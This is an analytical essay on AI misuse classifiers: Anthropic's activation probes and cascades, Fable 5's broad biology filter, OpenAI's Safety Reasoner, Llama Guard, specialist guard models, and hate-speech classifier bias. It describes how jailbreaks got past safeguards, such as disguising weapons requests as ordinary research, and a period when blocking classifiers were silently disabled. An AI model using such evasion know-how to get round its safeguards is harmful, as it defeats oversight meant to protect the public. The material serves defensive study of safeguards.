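Probes take almost no computing. The researchers' example uses Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. A probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version would need about 377,000 operations per token, while running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier would need about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many.

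A probe that scored each token separately would cause a lot of false alarms. Suppose that a user is writing a detective novel with a chatbot's help. The total z stays at −4 until the name of a poison pushes it up to 6 for a single token. That token alone would get a probability of 0.998, and the system would cut off the chapter. In training, Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the totals over 16 neighbouring tokens before applying σ:

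average at t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) / 16

In the novel, the average is (15 × −4 + 6) / 16, or about −3.4, which gives a probability of 0.03. A real synthesis protocol would keep the total high over many tokens, so its average would rise. In live use, the system keeps a running average in which older tokens gradually count for less, because this requires storing only one number.

Training a probe to score unfinished text is also difficult because the labels apply to whole exchanges. Two conversations might open with the same harmless paragraph before one turns to nerve agents. Ordinary training would count that paragraph as harmful in one case and harmless in the other, pushing the probe's score towards 0.5 for both. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each token's error by e raised to the power of its average score, so a token with an average of 4 counts about 3,000 times as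 much as one with an average of −4. Scoring the shared opening as harmless therefore adds almost nothing to the training loss, while a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation adds a great deal.

The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier red-teaming. Roughly 1.4% of attacks got past it, nearly as good a result as that of a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but the probe flagged more harmless science questions.

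The probe and the Haiku classifier worked better together than either did alone, because their mistakes overlapped less than those of two ordinary classifiers. Anthropic also argues that probes are harder to fool, since an attacker can shape what a model writes more easily than what happens inside it. That seems plausible, because a model has to work out what a disguised request means before it can answer usefully, and the probe can detect that.

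### How the finished system performed

The final system, which Cunningham and colleagues designed to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5, has the probe watch every exchange. If the probe's score passes a threshold, which happened for about 5.5% of traffic, the Haiku classifier reads the exchange too. The final score is a weighted average of the two models' totals:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

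The table compares it with the earlier designs. Costs are relative to the separate input and output classifiers.

| System | Test attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Relative cost | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 150 | 0.038% |
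| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe plus classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is in cost, with the final system costing about a fortieth as much as the exchange classifier. Anthropic estimates that it would add only about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month-long trial on real traffic in December 2025. Cunningham and colleagues compare it with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the older design refused just 0.073%, so the improvement is smaller than that comparison implies. The final system also refuses slightly more than the exchange classifier or the cascade does.

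Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, but no universal jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. This is good evidence that casual attackers will fail, but weaker evidence about experts with automated tools, because the paid programme had missed universal jailbreaks in the cascade that such experts later found.

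### Why Fable 5's biology filter was so broad

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use, but with extra classifiers. It has separate classifiers for cybersecurity and for biology and chemistry. Others cover distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers, and work on frontier AI development.

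The biology classifier responds to a different threat from the one that Sharma and colleagues had in mind. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 sets out two thresholds:

- **CB-1** concerns known chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use one.
- **CB-2** concerns new weapons. A model reaches it if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

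Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1. It judged that the model falls short of CB-2, but was much less confident of this than it was for earlier models. Experts who tested a version without safeguards reported that it sped up their research and filled gaps in their knowledge. They also found that it made arithmetic errors, wrote overoptimistic plans and offered few original ideas. Anthropic concluded that the model could probably speed up an expert team's work on a new biological weapon and make success more likely.

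That conclusion might have put the model over an earlier version of the threshold. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), CB-2 used to cover models that could "significantly help" such teams, but Anthropic changed this to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic added the new biology classifier anyway.

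Anthropic's older classifiers, which still run on Fable 5, block a narrow range of requests related to biological and chemical weapons. They are a poor defence against a well-funded team of biologists because, as Anthropic points out, sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research. Such a team would probably ask about protein design or how a virus assembles its outer shell, as a company developing gene therapies would, rather than how to make a weapon. A classifier that reads only the text therefore can't block the team's requests without also blocking the company's.

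Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It expected this to frustrate legitimate users, but the alternative was to delay the model for weeks or months while it refined the classifier. The decision mostly burdened biologists and patients, while everyone who wanted Fable 5 for something else got it sooner.

At launch, flagged requests in Anthropic's apps went to Claude Opus 4.8. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), that model lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. For developers who use Fable 5 through Anthropic's API, the system by default blocks a flagged request and returns a reason, but they can choose to have another model answer instead.

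### Redrawing the line

Anthropic began its August 2026 update by revising the constitution. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments and wrote detailed exceptions for harmless uses. More detailed rules about what is allowed produce more training examples of questions that look risky but aren't, and a broad filter makes most of its mistakes on these questions. The update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests.

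Anthropic explains the change with a diagram that orders requests from clearly benign, through dual-use, to clearly harmful. The launch classifier's boundary was well inside the benign part, so the classifier also blocked a wide "safety margin" of requests that were almost certainly harmless. The update moved the boundary closer to the dual-use part but kept it within the benign part. Users can now ask Fable 5 to interpret a lab result, explain symptoms or help with a biology course, and clinicians can get more help from it. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a fallback model, which is now Claude Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledges that this leaves Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

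Dual-use requests remained blocked, so the 85% drop must have come mostly from questions that Anthropic considers harmless. The launch filter was therefore far broader than the threat required, as Anthropic had said it would be. The remaining fallbacks will be harder to reduce by retraining, because many involve requests that Anthropic wants to restrict.

Later versions have kept this approach. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, describes the same biological safeguards that Fable 5 had. Fable 5.2 followed in November, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards. Mythos is available to organisations that apply for access.

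Opus 5, the model that receives Fable's flagged questions, has looser rules. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that biology questions don't trigger a fallback on Opus 5, because Anthropic considers it less dangerous in that area. Opus 5 still runs a biology classifier, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. A virologist whose question is flagged on Fable, Anthropic's most capable public model, can therefore often still get an answer from Opus 5, which suggests that the aim isn't to keep people from discussing virology.

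The cybersecurity classifiers work in much the same way but have a different boundary for what is allowed. On Opus 5, a probe checks every request and sends anything suspicious to a second model that reads both the input and the output, as in the January 2026 system. Scanning source code for vulnerabilities is allowed, while writing an exploit (code that takes advantage of a vulnerability) triggers a fallback. Anthropic has published a detailed list of the harms that Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers are and aren't meant to prevent.

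Separate classifiers let developers adjust one policy at a time. Anthropic loosened the biology filter in August. With Fable 5.1, it changed the cybersecurity rules to allow searches for vulnerabilities in source code and left the biology safeguards alone.

### OpenAI's topic filter

OpenAI also screens in stages, but its first stage sorts conversations by topic. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with their own first stage, which looks for signs of a jailbreak.

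A topic filter sends even a student's question about cell division to the slower model, whereas Anthropic's probe can let it through. A topic filter could also miss a conversation that avoids any recognisable biology, as many disguised requests are meant to do. But a probe trained to spot harmful exchanges has to learn a harder distinction than a filter that only has to recognise biology, and it could miss a dangerous question phrased in an unfamiliar way.

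The two companies' systems have become more alike. OpenAI now reads the main model's activations for some uses, and Anthropic's launch filter for Fable 5 came close to blocking biology by topic.

### When the classifiers don't run

Anthropic has other defences in case an attack gets past the real-time classifiers. Its safeguards plan from May 2025 includes more powerful classifiers that search for jailbreak attempts without having to keep up with a live conversation. Anthropic also pays outsiders to report weaknesses, gathers intelligence on likely attackers and has procedures for responding quickly to new jailbreaks.

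The Next Web reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's blocking classifiers had not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, where contractors rate and test models, and the platforms generated some 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging of flagged traffic. Many of the outside vendors that vetted the contractors had no screening that could have stopped even a CB-1 attacker.

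Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to review every message people had sent during those eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the models. Staff who read the 62 found no clear misuse, although a few were potentially dual-use. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk. It also concluded that other gaps of this kind were now more likely to exist.

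Neither this failure nor the 2025 bug that let through 128 extra tokens happened because the classifiers mistook harmful text for harmless text, so better training data or a better probe would not have prevented them. The Next Web noted that no rival had published anything comparable about its safeguards, so it is hard to tell whether Anthropic's lapse was unusual.

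## How much do the two jobs share?

A filtering system has several parts: a written policy, training data, the classifier's weights (the numbers it learns in training), thresholds, the software that runs it, penalties and appeals, and staff. A company can share some of these between content moderation and weapons blocking and keep others separate. Two filters that run on the same software but follow different rules share much less than two labels from one model.

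Among Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, Meta shares the most, because Llama Guard 4 does both jobs with one set of weights. Anthropic's weapons classifiers are the most separate, because it trains them only on weapons-related rules. OpenAI is in between. It has used one pipeline for both biology and self-harm, which is an ordinary content-moderation category.

### OpenAI's Safety Reasoner

Safety Reasoner is the internal model on which OpenAI based gpt-oss-safeguard. It reads a policy, reasons about a text and gives a verdict. To train it, OpenAI gave it policies and texts to label and rewarded it for matching the judgments of human experts. In October 2025, OpenAI described how the model fits into its safeguards for biology and self-harm:

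1. Small, fast classifiers, like those behind the moderation endpoint, read the traffic. They decide only whether a text belongs to a domain of interest, such as biology, and OpenAI tunes them for high recall.
2. Safety Reasoner reviews what they pass on and places the chatbot's answer in a detailed taxonomy.
3. The system uses that result to decide how to respond, for example by blocking the answer.

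Suppose one user asks why some bacteria resist antibiotics, a second wants help making a dangerous strain resistant, and a third writes that they want to hurt themselves. The biology classifier should send the first two conversations to Safety Reasoner, and the self-harm classifier should send the third. Safety Reasoner would probably clear the first answer and flag the second. Cutting off a kind and sensible reply to the third user would be terrible, so the policy has to flag answers that encourage self-harm and allow supportive ones. All three cases use the same pipeline, but biology and self-harm need different definitions of a bad answer.

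OpenAI names biology and self-harm only as examples, so hate speech may have gone through the same pipeline. Safety Reasoner also checks images and Sora 2 videos step by step while OpenAI's models generate them. The rules for images presumably cover sexual and violent content, so the tool would moderate content as well as filter for weapons.

The system that guards GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, covers a narrower range of content. Its first tier filters for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, so a racist joke should not reach the second tier. Astra's system card does cover hate, in tests of how the main model behaves without its classifiers. OpenAI describes the second tier as a "specially trained" reasoner similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, which could mean that the weapons filter now has its own weights. OpenAI clearly reuses the design, but it is less clear whether it reuses the same model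 for speech.

Knowing that two filters use the same architecture tells you little about how well each one works. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that, on deliberately difficult examples, the two-tier system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases but only 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases. On prompts alone, the figures were 87.7% and 74.9%. Cybersecurity may be harder to judge, or its test set may have been tougher.

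### Policies and training data

The two jobs differ most in their written rules. OpenAI's definition of hate takes a sentence or two, and anyone can read it. Its biology policy comes from threat modelling. OpenAI works through scenarios with different pathogens and attackers, identifies the steps where an attacker would probably get stuck, and restricts help with those steps. It also held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists to prepare for models that could help experts create new pathogens.

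OpenAI has shown the scenarios to selected outsiders but won't publish them, because the details could help an attacker. Publishing the rules on hate speech doesn't carry that risk. The secrecy makes weapons filters harder to hold to account. A user who thinks the hate classifier made a mistake can compare its decision with the published rule, while a biologist whose question gets blocked may have no way of knowing exactly which rule applied.

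Weapons policies can also set different rules for different users. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, provide an example from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Their benchmark has 542 prompts in three groups:

- 249 prompts concern the most dangerous topics, such as obtaining live high-risk pathogens, and models should refuse them for general users.
- 149 concern dual-use research, which models should refuse for general users but could answer for verified scientists.
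- 144 concern harmless biology, including basic questions about risky topics, and models should always answer them.

A speech policy rarely asks for a user's institutional affiliation.

Meta defines hate and weapons separately, but in the same list of categories given to Llama Guard. Anthropic separates its rules further. The constitution that Cunningham and colleagues used covers CBRN weapons, so a classifier trained on it isn't taught to flag racial slurs. To block them, Anthropic needs another classifier or has to rely on the main model.

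Separate policies usually require separate training data. Examples of hate can come from real traffic, while Anthropic generates most of its weapons examples. When OpenAI trains its main model to refuse dangerous biology requests, it uses some production traffic along with synthetic and semi-synthetic examples based on its threat scenarios.

Meta, by contrast, trained Llama Guard 4 on a single dataset that combined the data behind two earlier Llama Guard models with new examples, according to the model card that NVIDIA hosts. The same training therefore covered both anthrax and ethnic slurs. The model may not have learned to handle both equally well, since the first Llama Guard's data contained far fewer prompts about weapons than about violence and hate.

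### Weights and thresholds

Sharing weights means using the same trained model for both jobs. Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation endpoint both do this. Anthropic uses separate classifiers even for different kinds of catastrophic misuse. Fable 5 has one for biology and chemistry and another for cybersecurity.

The usual reason for sharing weights is to save computing. If every policy had its own large classifier, the company would have to run several models over every message. Linear probes weaken this argument because they need so little computing. Going by Cunningham and colleagues' figures, a company could run twenty probes, one for each policy, with about a thousandth of the computing that one small separate classifier needs.

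Probes do take work to maintain. Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each one. Twenty policies and five current models would mean 100 probes to train and test. That is a nuisance, but the work doesn't grow with the number of conversations, as the compute for running a large classifier on each one does.

Thresholds for the two jobs are easy to keep separate. A developer using OpenAI's endpoint can block hate at 0.9 and illicit/violent content at 0.5. With Llama Guard, this requires a separate run for each category, which takes more computing time. Anthropic calibrates its weapons classifiers by choosing how much ordinary traffic it is willing to flag, and that choice doesn't depend on its tolerance for insults.

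Companies adjust safeguards one area at a time, so stricter cybersecurity safeguards don't require a stricter rule about offensive jokes. OpenAI estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on its previous models. It acknowledges that this causes friction for harmless users and lets them retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

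### Software, penalties and staff

The software that runs the classifiers is the easiest layer to share. It intercepts the message, calls the classifier, pauses the answer if necessary and tells the user what happened. These steps are much the same whether the problem is a slur or a synthesis route. OpenAI describes a common monitor design for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, with details adapted to each area.

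A mistaken setting switched off Anthropic's blocking classifiers on its human feedback platforms. If the two jobs share software, a similar mistake can disable the classifiers for both at once, however good they are and even if their policies and training data are separate.

Penalties overlap too, but weapons enforcement has an extra option in trusted access, which can let vetted users do far more with a model. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit under the standard safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for vetted cybersecurity defenders. It is hard to imagine a similar programme that lets users generate hate speech once they have proved their identity.

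For a biologist, applying for trusted access works as a sort of appeal. But it only establishes that the biologist is trustworthy, not that the classifier was wrong to block the question, so the next biologist who asks it will also be blocked.

The two jobs also need people with different expertise. OpenAI asked subject-matter experts in biology and cybersecurity to validate the examples it uses to test its monitor. Marshall and colleagues had 15 specialists with doctorates write their prompts. A virologist has no special insight into whether a joke demeans an ethnic group, and an experienced hate-speech moderator probably can't spot the dangerous step in a laboratory protocol. The same managers could still supervise both groups, and critics may care more about who makes the decisions than about who labels the examples.

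### Evidence from outside the companies

Tests of finished products give some idea of how companies arrange their filters. When a filter outside the main model stops an answer, the API (the interface developers use) often returns a code indicating this. Marshall and colleagues recorded these codes and the model's own refusals, which revealed a striking change at Google.

In May 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 45.5% of the benchmark's risky prompts, and none of those refusals came from the API. On July 2, it refused 73.5%, and almost all of those refusals came from the API. Its answers to the harmless prompts barely changed. Google had probably added or switched on a filter outside the model between the two tests. The results don't show whether that filter also handles hate speech, but its accuracy on biology suggests that Google designed at least part of it for biology.

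The same benchmark shows that Anthropic's biology safeguards vary by model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the risky prompts, while Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 41.1%. Marshall and colleagues attribute the gap to Anthropic concentrating its strongest protections on its most capable models. This makes sense for uplift, because a weaker model provides less of it, but not for hate speech, which a weaker model can still write. Anthropic would therefore have good reason to deploy the two filters on different models even if they used identical technology.

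xAI's results are harder to interpret. Grok 4.20's refusal rate fell from 80.2% to 68.0% between the two test dates, which could reflect a change to the model, a filter or both.

There is also a little evidence about Meta's own chatbot, which may not use the same safeguards that Meta releases to developers. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) reports that Meta's latest model seemed to reject some prompts because of a single word. Either a keyword filter or an oversensitive classifier would explain this. This is weak evidence because it is one tester's impression.

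### Are specialist classifiers better?

If one general classifier handled weapons as well as a specialist did, there would be little technical reason to use separate classifiers. Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*. They wrote 631 prompts that ask a chatbot to design a toxic protein, and tested how many of them different input classifiers would stop. They built their own specialist, BioSafe-Guard, by taking a language model trained on biomedical papers and training it further on just 300 toxin prompts and 300 harmless prompts about protein design.

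The table gives the results with Llama 3.1 8B as the main model. That model refuses almost none of the toxin prompts by itself, so nearly all of the refusals come from the filters. The last column shows the model's score on ordinary biology exam questions, which falls if a filter blocks them.

| Filter | Toxin prompts refused | Harmless protein prompts refused | Biology exam score |
|---|---|---|---|
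| None | 0.2% | 0.0% | 46.7% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 24.7% | 9.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 84.2% | 11.3% | 46.7% |
| BERT-large, same training data as the specialist | 97.5% | 0.7% | 20.6% |
| BioSafe-Guard | 98.9% | 1.0% | 45.9% |

BioSafe-Guard stops more of the toxin prompts than Llama Guard 3 and blocks about a tenth as many of the harmless protein prompts. But the test favors this specialized classifier because Quan and colleagues drew its training prompts from the same protein database as the test prompts, though no prompt appears in both sets. When they disguised requests as legitimate research, BioSafe-Guard's detection rate fell to 92.0%.

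The general models may also have been following a different policy. Llama Guard's weapons category covers indiscriminate weapons, and many of the proteins in the test, which come from arthropods, molluscs, reptiles and bacteria, would be poorly suited to mass destruction. Some of Llama Guard's apparent misses could therefore be correct under its own rules. The difference in policy doesn't explain why it blocked more than one in ten of the harmless prompts.

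The BERT-large classifier was trained on the same 600 examples as BioSafe-Guard but started from a general language model. It did very well on protein prompts, but apparently blocked so many ordinary biology questions that the exam score fell by more than half. A classifier trained on a small specialist dataset can work on prompts like its training examples and fail badly on the rest of the subject. The model's earlier training mattered as much as the examples.

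Good performance on harmful speech also doesn't predict good performance on weapons. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports F1 scores of 79.2% for ShieldGemma 9B and 79.1% for Llama Guard 3 on OpenAI's 2022 moderation data, which covers hate, harassment, violence, self-harm and sexual content. But Llama Guard 3 catches more than three times as many of Quan and colleagues' toxin prompts as ShieldGemma 9B does.

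ShieldGemma also does poorly on cybersecurity. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested guard models on several kinds of harmful cyber request, including malware and phishing. ShieldGemma 9B caught between 14% and 44% of them, depending on the kind, and the 2-billion-parameter version caught almost none. Llama Guard 4 caught between 70% and 87%, with false-positive rates below 2%. General guard models therefore range from fairly good to close to useless at detecting dangerous technical requests.

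None of these tests compares CBRN and hate within a single guard model. Meta could publish that comparison for Llama Guard 4, but its model card gives only averages across categories. OpenAI's scores for its endpoint don't provide the comparison either, because the illicit/violent category covers far more than weapons.

### One model with specialist data

Choi and colleagues' main experiment suggests that a classifier can handle specialist content well without specializing in it. They built ExpGuard, a guard model for finance, medicine and law, where harmful requests often depend on jargon. In one of their examples, a user asks how to hide high "haircuts" in asset valuations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's assumed value to allow for risk, so the user wants to mislead people about that risk. A classifier that doesn't recognize the financial term might treat the request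 as one about hair.

The researchers trained ExpGuard on about 20,000 examples from these fields and about 37,000 general ones. On specialist prompts, it scored an F1 of 93.3%, compared with 84.4% for WildGuard, the best of the general guard models. On general safety benchmarks, it averaged 85.7%, slightly above WildGuard's 84.2%.

They then retrained the model without the specialist examples. Its score on specialist prompts fell to 85.3%, about the same as WildGuard's, so nearly all of the advantage came from those examples. Its general score also fell, but only to 85.1%, so adding the examples had not hurt general performance and may have improved it slightly.

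This is the best evidence for sharing weights, but it has limits. The researchers created the specialist training and test examples in much the same way, and none of the three fields involves weapons. Financial deception may also be easier to learn from Wikipedia-based examples than the details of virology are. Still, if adding law and medicine doesn't make a guard model worse at detecting hate speech, adding biology probably won't either.

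Hosted moderation services did very badly on the same specialist prompts. OpenAI's endpoint scored 0.5% and Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety scored 14.1%, although both scored around 80% on OpenAI's moderation data. They probably did badly because their category lists left out most of the harms in the test. OpenAI's score would fit the older version of its endpoint, which had no category for advice on wrongdoing.

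Some weapons content is beyond any ordinary text classifier, shared or specialist. A chatbot can write a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid, which looks like gibberish to most readers. Quan and colleagues used biological software to pick out strings that resembled real proteins and were probably toxic. When five general language models judged the same outputs, the best recognised 17.5% of the sequences the software had flagged. Nobody made the proteins to test the software's predictions. But a filter for such outputs would need tools that predict protein structure and toxicity. These have no use in moderating speech, and the researchers consider them too expensive to run on live conversations.

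### What sharing saves and costs

Policy-conditioned classifiers are a middle option, in which one set of weights applies a different written policy to each domain. OpenAI values Safety Reasoner largely because its policy is quick to change. The company can launch a new model under a strict policy, watch what happens and then loosen the policy faster than it could retrain a classifier. A small team could use the same approach to run a dozen policies without building a dataset for each.

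Safety reasoning takes a lot of compute, as much as 16% of OpenAI's total in some recent launches as of October 2025. Accuracy can also suffer, so OpenAI suggests training dedicated classifiers for more complex risks.

Yet OpenAI also recommends policy-reading models when harms are changing, small classifiers can't handle the nuance, or there are too few examples to train on. Both pieces of advice apply to biological weapons, which are a complex risk with very few real examples. Anthropic generates the missing examples and trains dedicated classifiers, while OpenAI trains its reasoning model specially for the job. Both companies put extra training into the weapons filter, which suggests that neither expects a general-purpose moderator with a good written policy to be enough.

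A small developer, by contrast, can download Llama Guard and in an afternoon have some protection against both hate speech and requests for help with weapons, but it probably lacks the expertise to build a biology classifier. If its chatbot runs on a weak model that offers little uplift, a mediocre weapons filter may be adequate. A specialist classifier becomes more worthwhile as the chatbot's model becomes more capable, because each missed request could do more harm.

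Sharing weights, unlike sharing software, also means that a change made for one job can affect the other. If a company retrains a shared model to allow more political satire, it has to check that the model still catches requests about pathogens, and vice versa. The ExpGuard result suggests that such side effects can be small, but a company would be foolish to assume so for mass-casualty weapons. With separate weights, it can change the satire rule without retesting the weapons filter.

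The table shows which layers each company uses for both speech policy and weapons blocking. The answers for cells marked "not checked" may well be public.

| Layer | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta (Llama Guard 4) | Google, Microsoft and xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written policy | Separate | Weapons classifiers have their own; hate not checked | One list with separate definitions | Not checked |
| Training data | Shared within the moderation endpoint; weapons monitor not checked | Weapons classifiers have their own; hate not checked | Shared | Not checked |
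| Weights | Shared within the endpoint; possibly shared in Safety Reasoner | Weapons classifiers have their own; hate not checked | Shared | Not checked |
| Thresholds | Separate | Set separately for weapons; hate not checked | One by default; separate if the developer runs each category alone | Not checked |
| Serving software | Same pipeline for biology and self-harm in 2025; hate unclear | Similar design for biology and cybersecurity; hate not checked | Shared | Gemini 3.1 Pro probably has a biology filter outside the model; the rest not checked |
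| Penalties and appeals | Trusted access for biology and cybersecurity; appeals not checked | Trusted access for vetted users; appeals not checked | Left to the developer | Not checked |
| Staff | Subject experts for biology and cybersecurity; team structure not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

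## Where does each kind of classifier go wrong?

Suppose that a chatbot handles 10 million exchanges a day. One in 100 breaks a policy on hate speech, and one in a million comes from somebody who wants help with a weapon. The company runs a separate classifier for each problem. Both catch 95% of violations and wrongly flag 0.05% of everything else. These figures are illustrative, though 0.05% is also the share of ordinary traffic that Cunningham and colleagues' finished weapons filter flagged. A day's results would look like this:

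| | Hate speech | Weapons help |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 100,000 | 10 |
| Violations caught | 95,000 | 9.5 |
| Harmless exchanges flagged | 4,950 | 5,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | 95% | 0.2% |

The two classifiers are equally accurate and make almost the same number of false flags. But about 19 in 20 of the hate classifier's flags are right, compared with about 1 in 500 of the weapons classifier's, entirely because weapons requests are so rare. For 95% of its flags to be right, the weapons classifier could make only one false flag every two days, so its false-positive rate would have to fall by a factor of 10,000.

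### Why a company might accept the second figure

The 5,000 false weapons flags amount to one exchange in 2,000. If each flag sends a harmless question to a somewhat weaker model, 5,000 answers a day are slightly worse, and the company stops nine or ten people who want a weapon. Most of those people would never have managed to build one. Suppose that only one in 10,000 would have carried out an attack with the chatbot's help. The filter would then interrupt about 5.3 million harmless exchanges for every attack it prevented. That would annoy a lot of people, but it is probably worth it if the attack would have killed thousands.

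Blocking hate speech prevents much less harm than blocking catastrophic misuse, so it justifies fewer false flags. A company that blocked 500 harmless jokes and history questions to stop one slur would have a bad product and would suppress a lot of legitimate speech.

The general rule is to block an exchange when the expected cost of allowing it exceeds the expected cost of blocking it:

p × M > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F / (F + M)

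- **p** is the probability that the exchange breaks the policy.
- **M** is the cost of missing a violation.
- **F** is the cost of blocking something harmless.

If a missed slur and a blocked joke are equally bad, the threshold for hate is 0.5. If a missed weapons request is 10,000 times as bad as a blocked biology question, the threshold for weapons is about 0.0001. In the example, the average weapons flag has a 0.002 probability of being right, which is well above the weapons threshold but far below the hate threshold. The weapons filter would block almost nothing if it used the hate threshold, while the hate filter, using the weapons threshold, would block anything with a 1-in-10,000 chance of being hateful, which might include most conversations about race or religion.

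Harmful examples are far more common in a classifier's training data than in real traffic, so its scores are not true probabilities. A weapons classifier can return 0.9 for an exchange that is almost certainly innocent. Even if a company used the same threshold for content moderation and for blocking catastrophic misuse, that threshold would correspond to a different probability of harm in each.

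The weak point in this argument is that nobody knows the value of M for weapons, and a large enough M would justify blocking all of biology. M also depends on what else an attacker could use. In Marshall and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-V3.1, which anyone can download, answered 379 of the 398 prompts that models are supposed to refuse. The filter is therefore most useful where the guarded model can do something that freely available models can't.

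### Errors in hate-speech classification

Researchers have known for years that hate-speech classifiers make more mistakes on text by or about some groups than others. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of the field, covers the early findings. In 2018, Dixon and colleagues showed that classifiers can wrongly learn to treat words for a group of people as signs of toxicity if those words appear mostly in abusive training examples. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that models trained on popular datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. In 2021, Dias Oliva and colleagues found that a widely used toxicity scorer rated the tweets of many prominent American drag queens as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

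Some of this bias comes from the people who label the data. The review describes research from 2022 that found annotators with stronger racist beliefs were more lenient towards anti-Black language and harsher on African American English. A classifier trained on their labels would learn both biases.

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five commercial services for these problems, using more than five million queries and four public datasets. Each dataset was split about evenly between hateful and harmless text. The table shows two of them. Civil Comments contains longer comments with mostly explicit hate, while the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) focuses on stereotypes and implied insults.

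| Service | Civil Comments: harmless text flagged | Civil Comments: hate missed | SBIC: harmless text flagged | SBIC: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI's endpoint | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Perspective (Google's Jigsaw) | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

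These rates are far worse than those in the worked example. If OpenAI's endpoint made errors on the imaginary chatbot's traffic at the same rates as on Civil Comments, only about 4% of its hate flags would be correct. The real share should be much higher, because ordinary traffic has far fewer borderline cases than a benchmark. Still, the fact that hate is more common than weapons requests doesn't guarantee that a hate classifier's flags are reliable.

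The averages hide large differences between groups. On one dataset, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people. Half of the texts were harmless, so the service wrongly flagged at least 185 of those 200.

To find out why, Hartmann and colleagues changed only the word for a group in each sentence. Most minority terms raised the hate score. The word "gay" raised it by 0.24 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.05 for the broader label "LGBTQ+". But terms for Latino people usually scored slightly lower than the equivalent terms for white people. OpenAI's endpoint showed the least bias of the five services.

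A likely cause, which Dixon and colleagues identified, is training data in which neutral words for minorities appear mostly in sentences labelled hateful. In another of the audit's datasets, annotators had labelled 85% of the sentences containing such words as hateful. A classifier trained on similar data would learn to treat the words themselves as evidence of hate. It would then flag harmless sentences that mention a minority and miss insults that don't name one, and the audit found both kinds of error.

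The researchers also read about 2,000 of the mistakes. Among the harmless texts that OpenAI's endpoint flagged, 27% were neutral or descriptive statements that mentioned a group, 10% used a slur that its targets have reclaimed, and 6% were counter-speech, meaning replies that challenge hate and often repeat its words. Another 23% may not be errors, because the researchers either thought the text was hateful after all or couldn't decide. More training won't settle these cases, because hate speech researchers don't agree on them.

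Hartmann and colleagues ran their tests between March and August 2024, and OpenAI has since replaced the model they tested. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven systems, including the newer model. It tested them on about 1.3 million sentences, built from templates such as "All [group] are [insult]" and covering 125 groups. Because every group was paired with the same insults, any difference in score between two groups came from which group was named.

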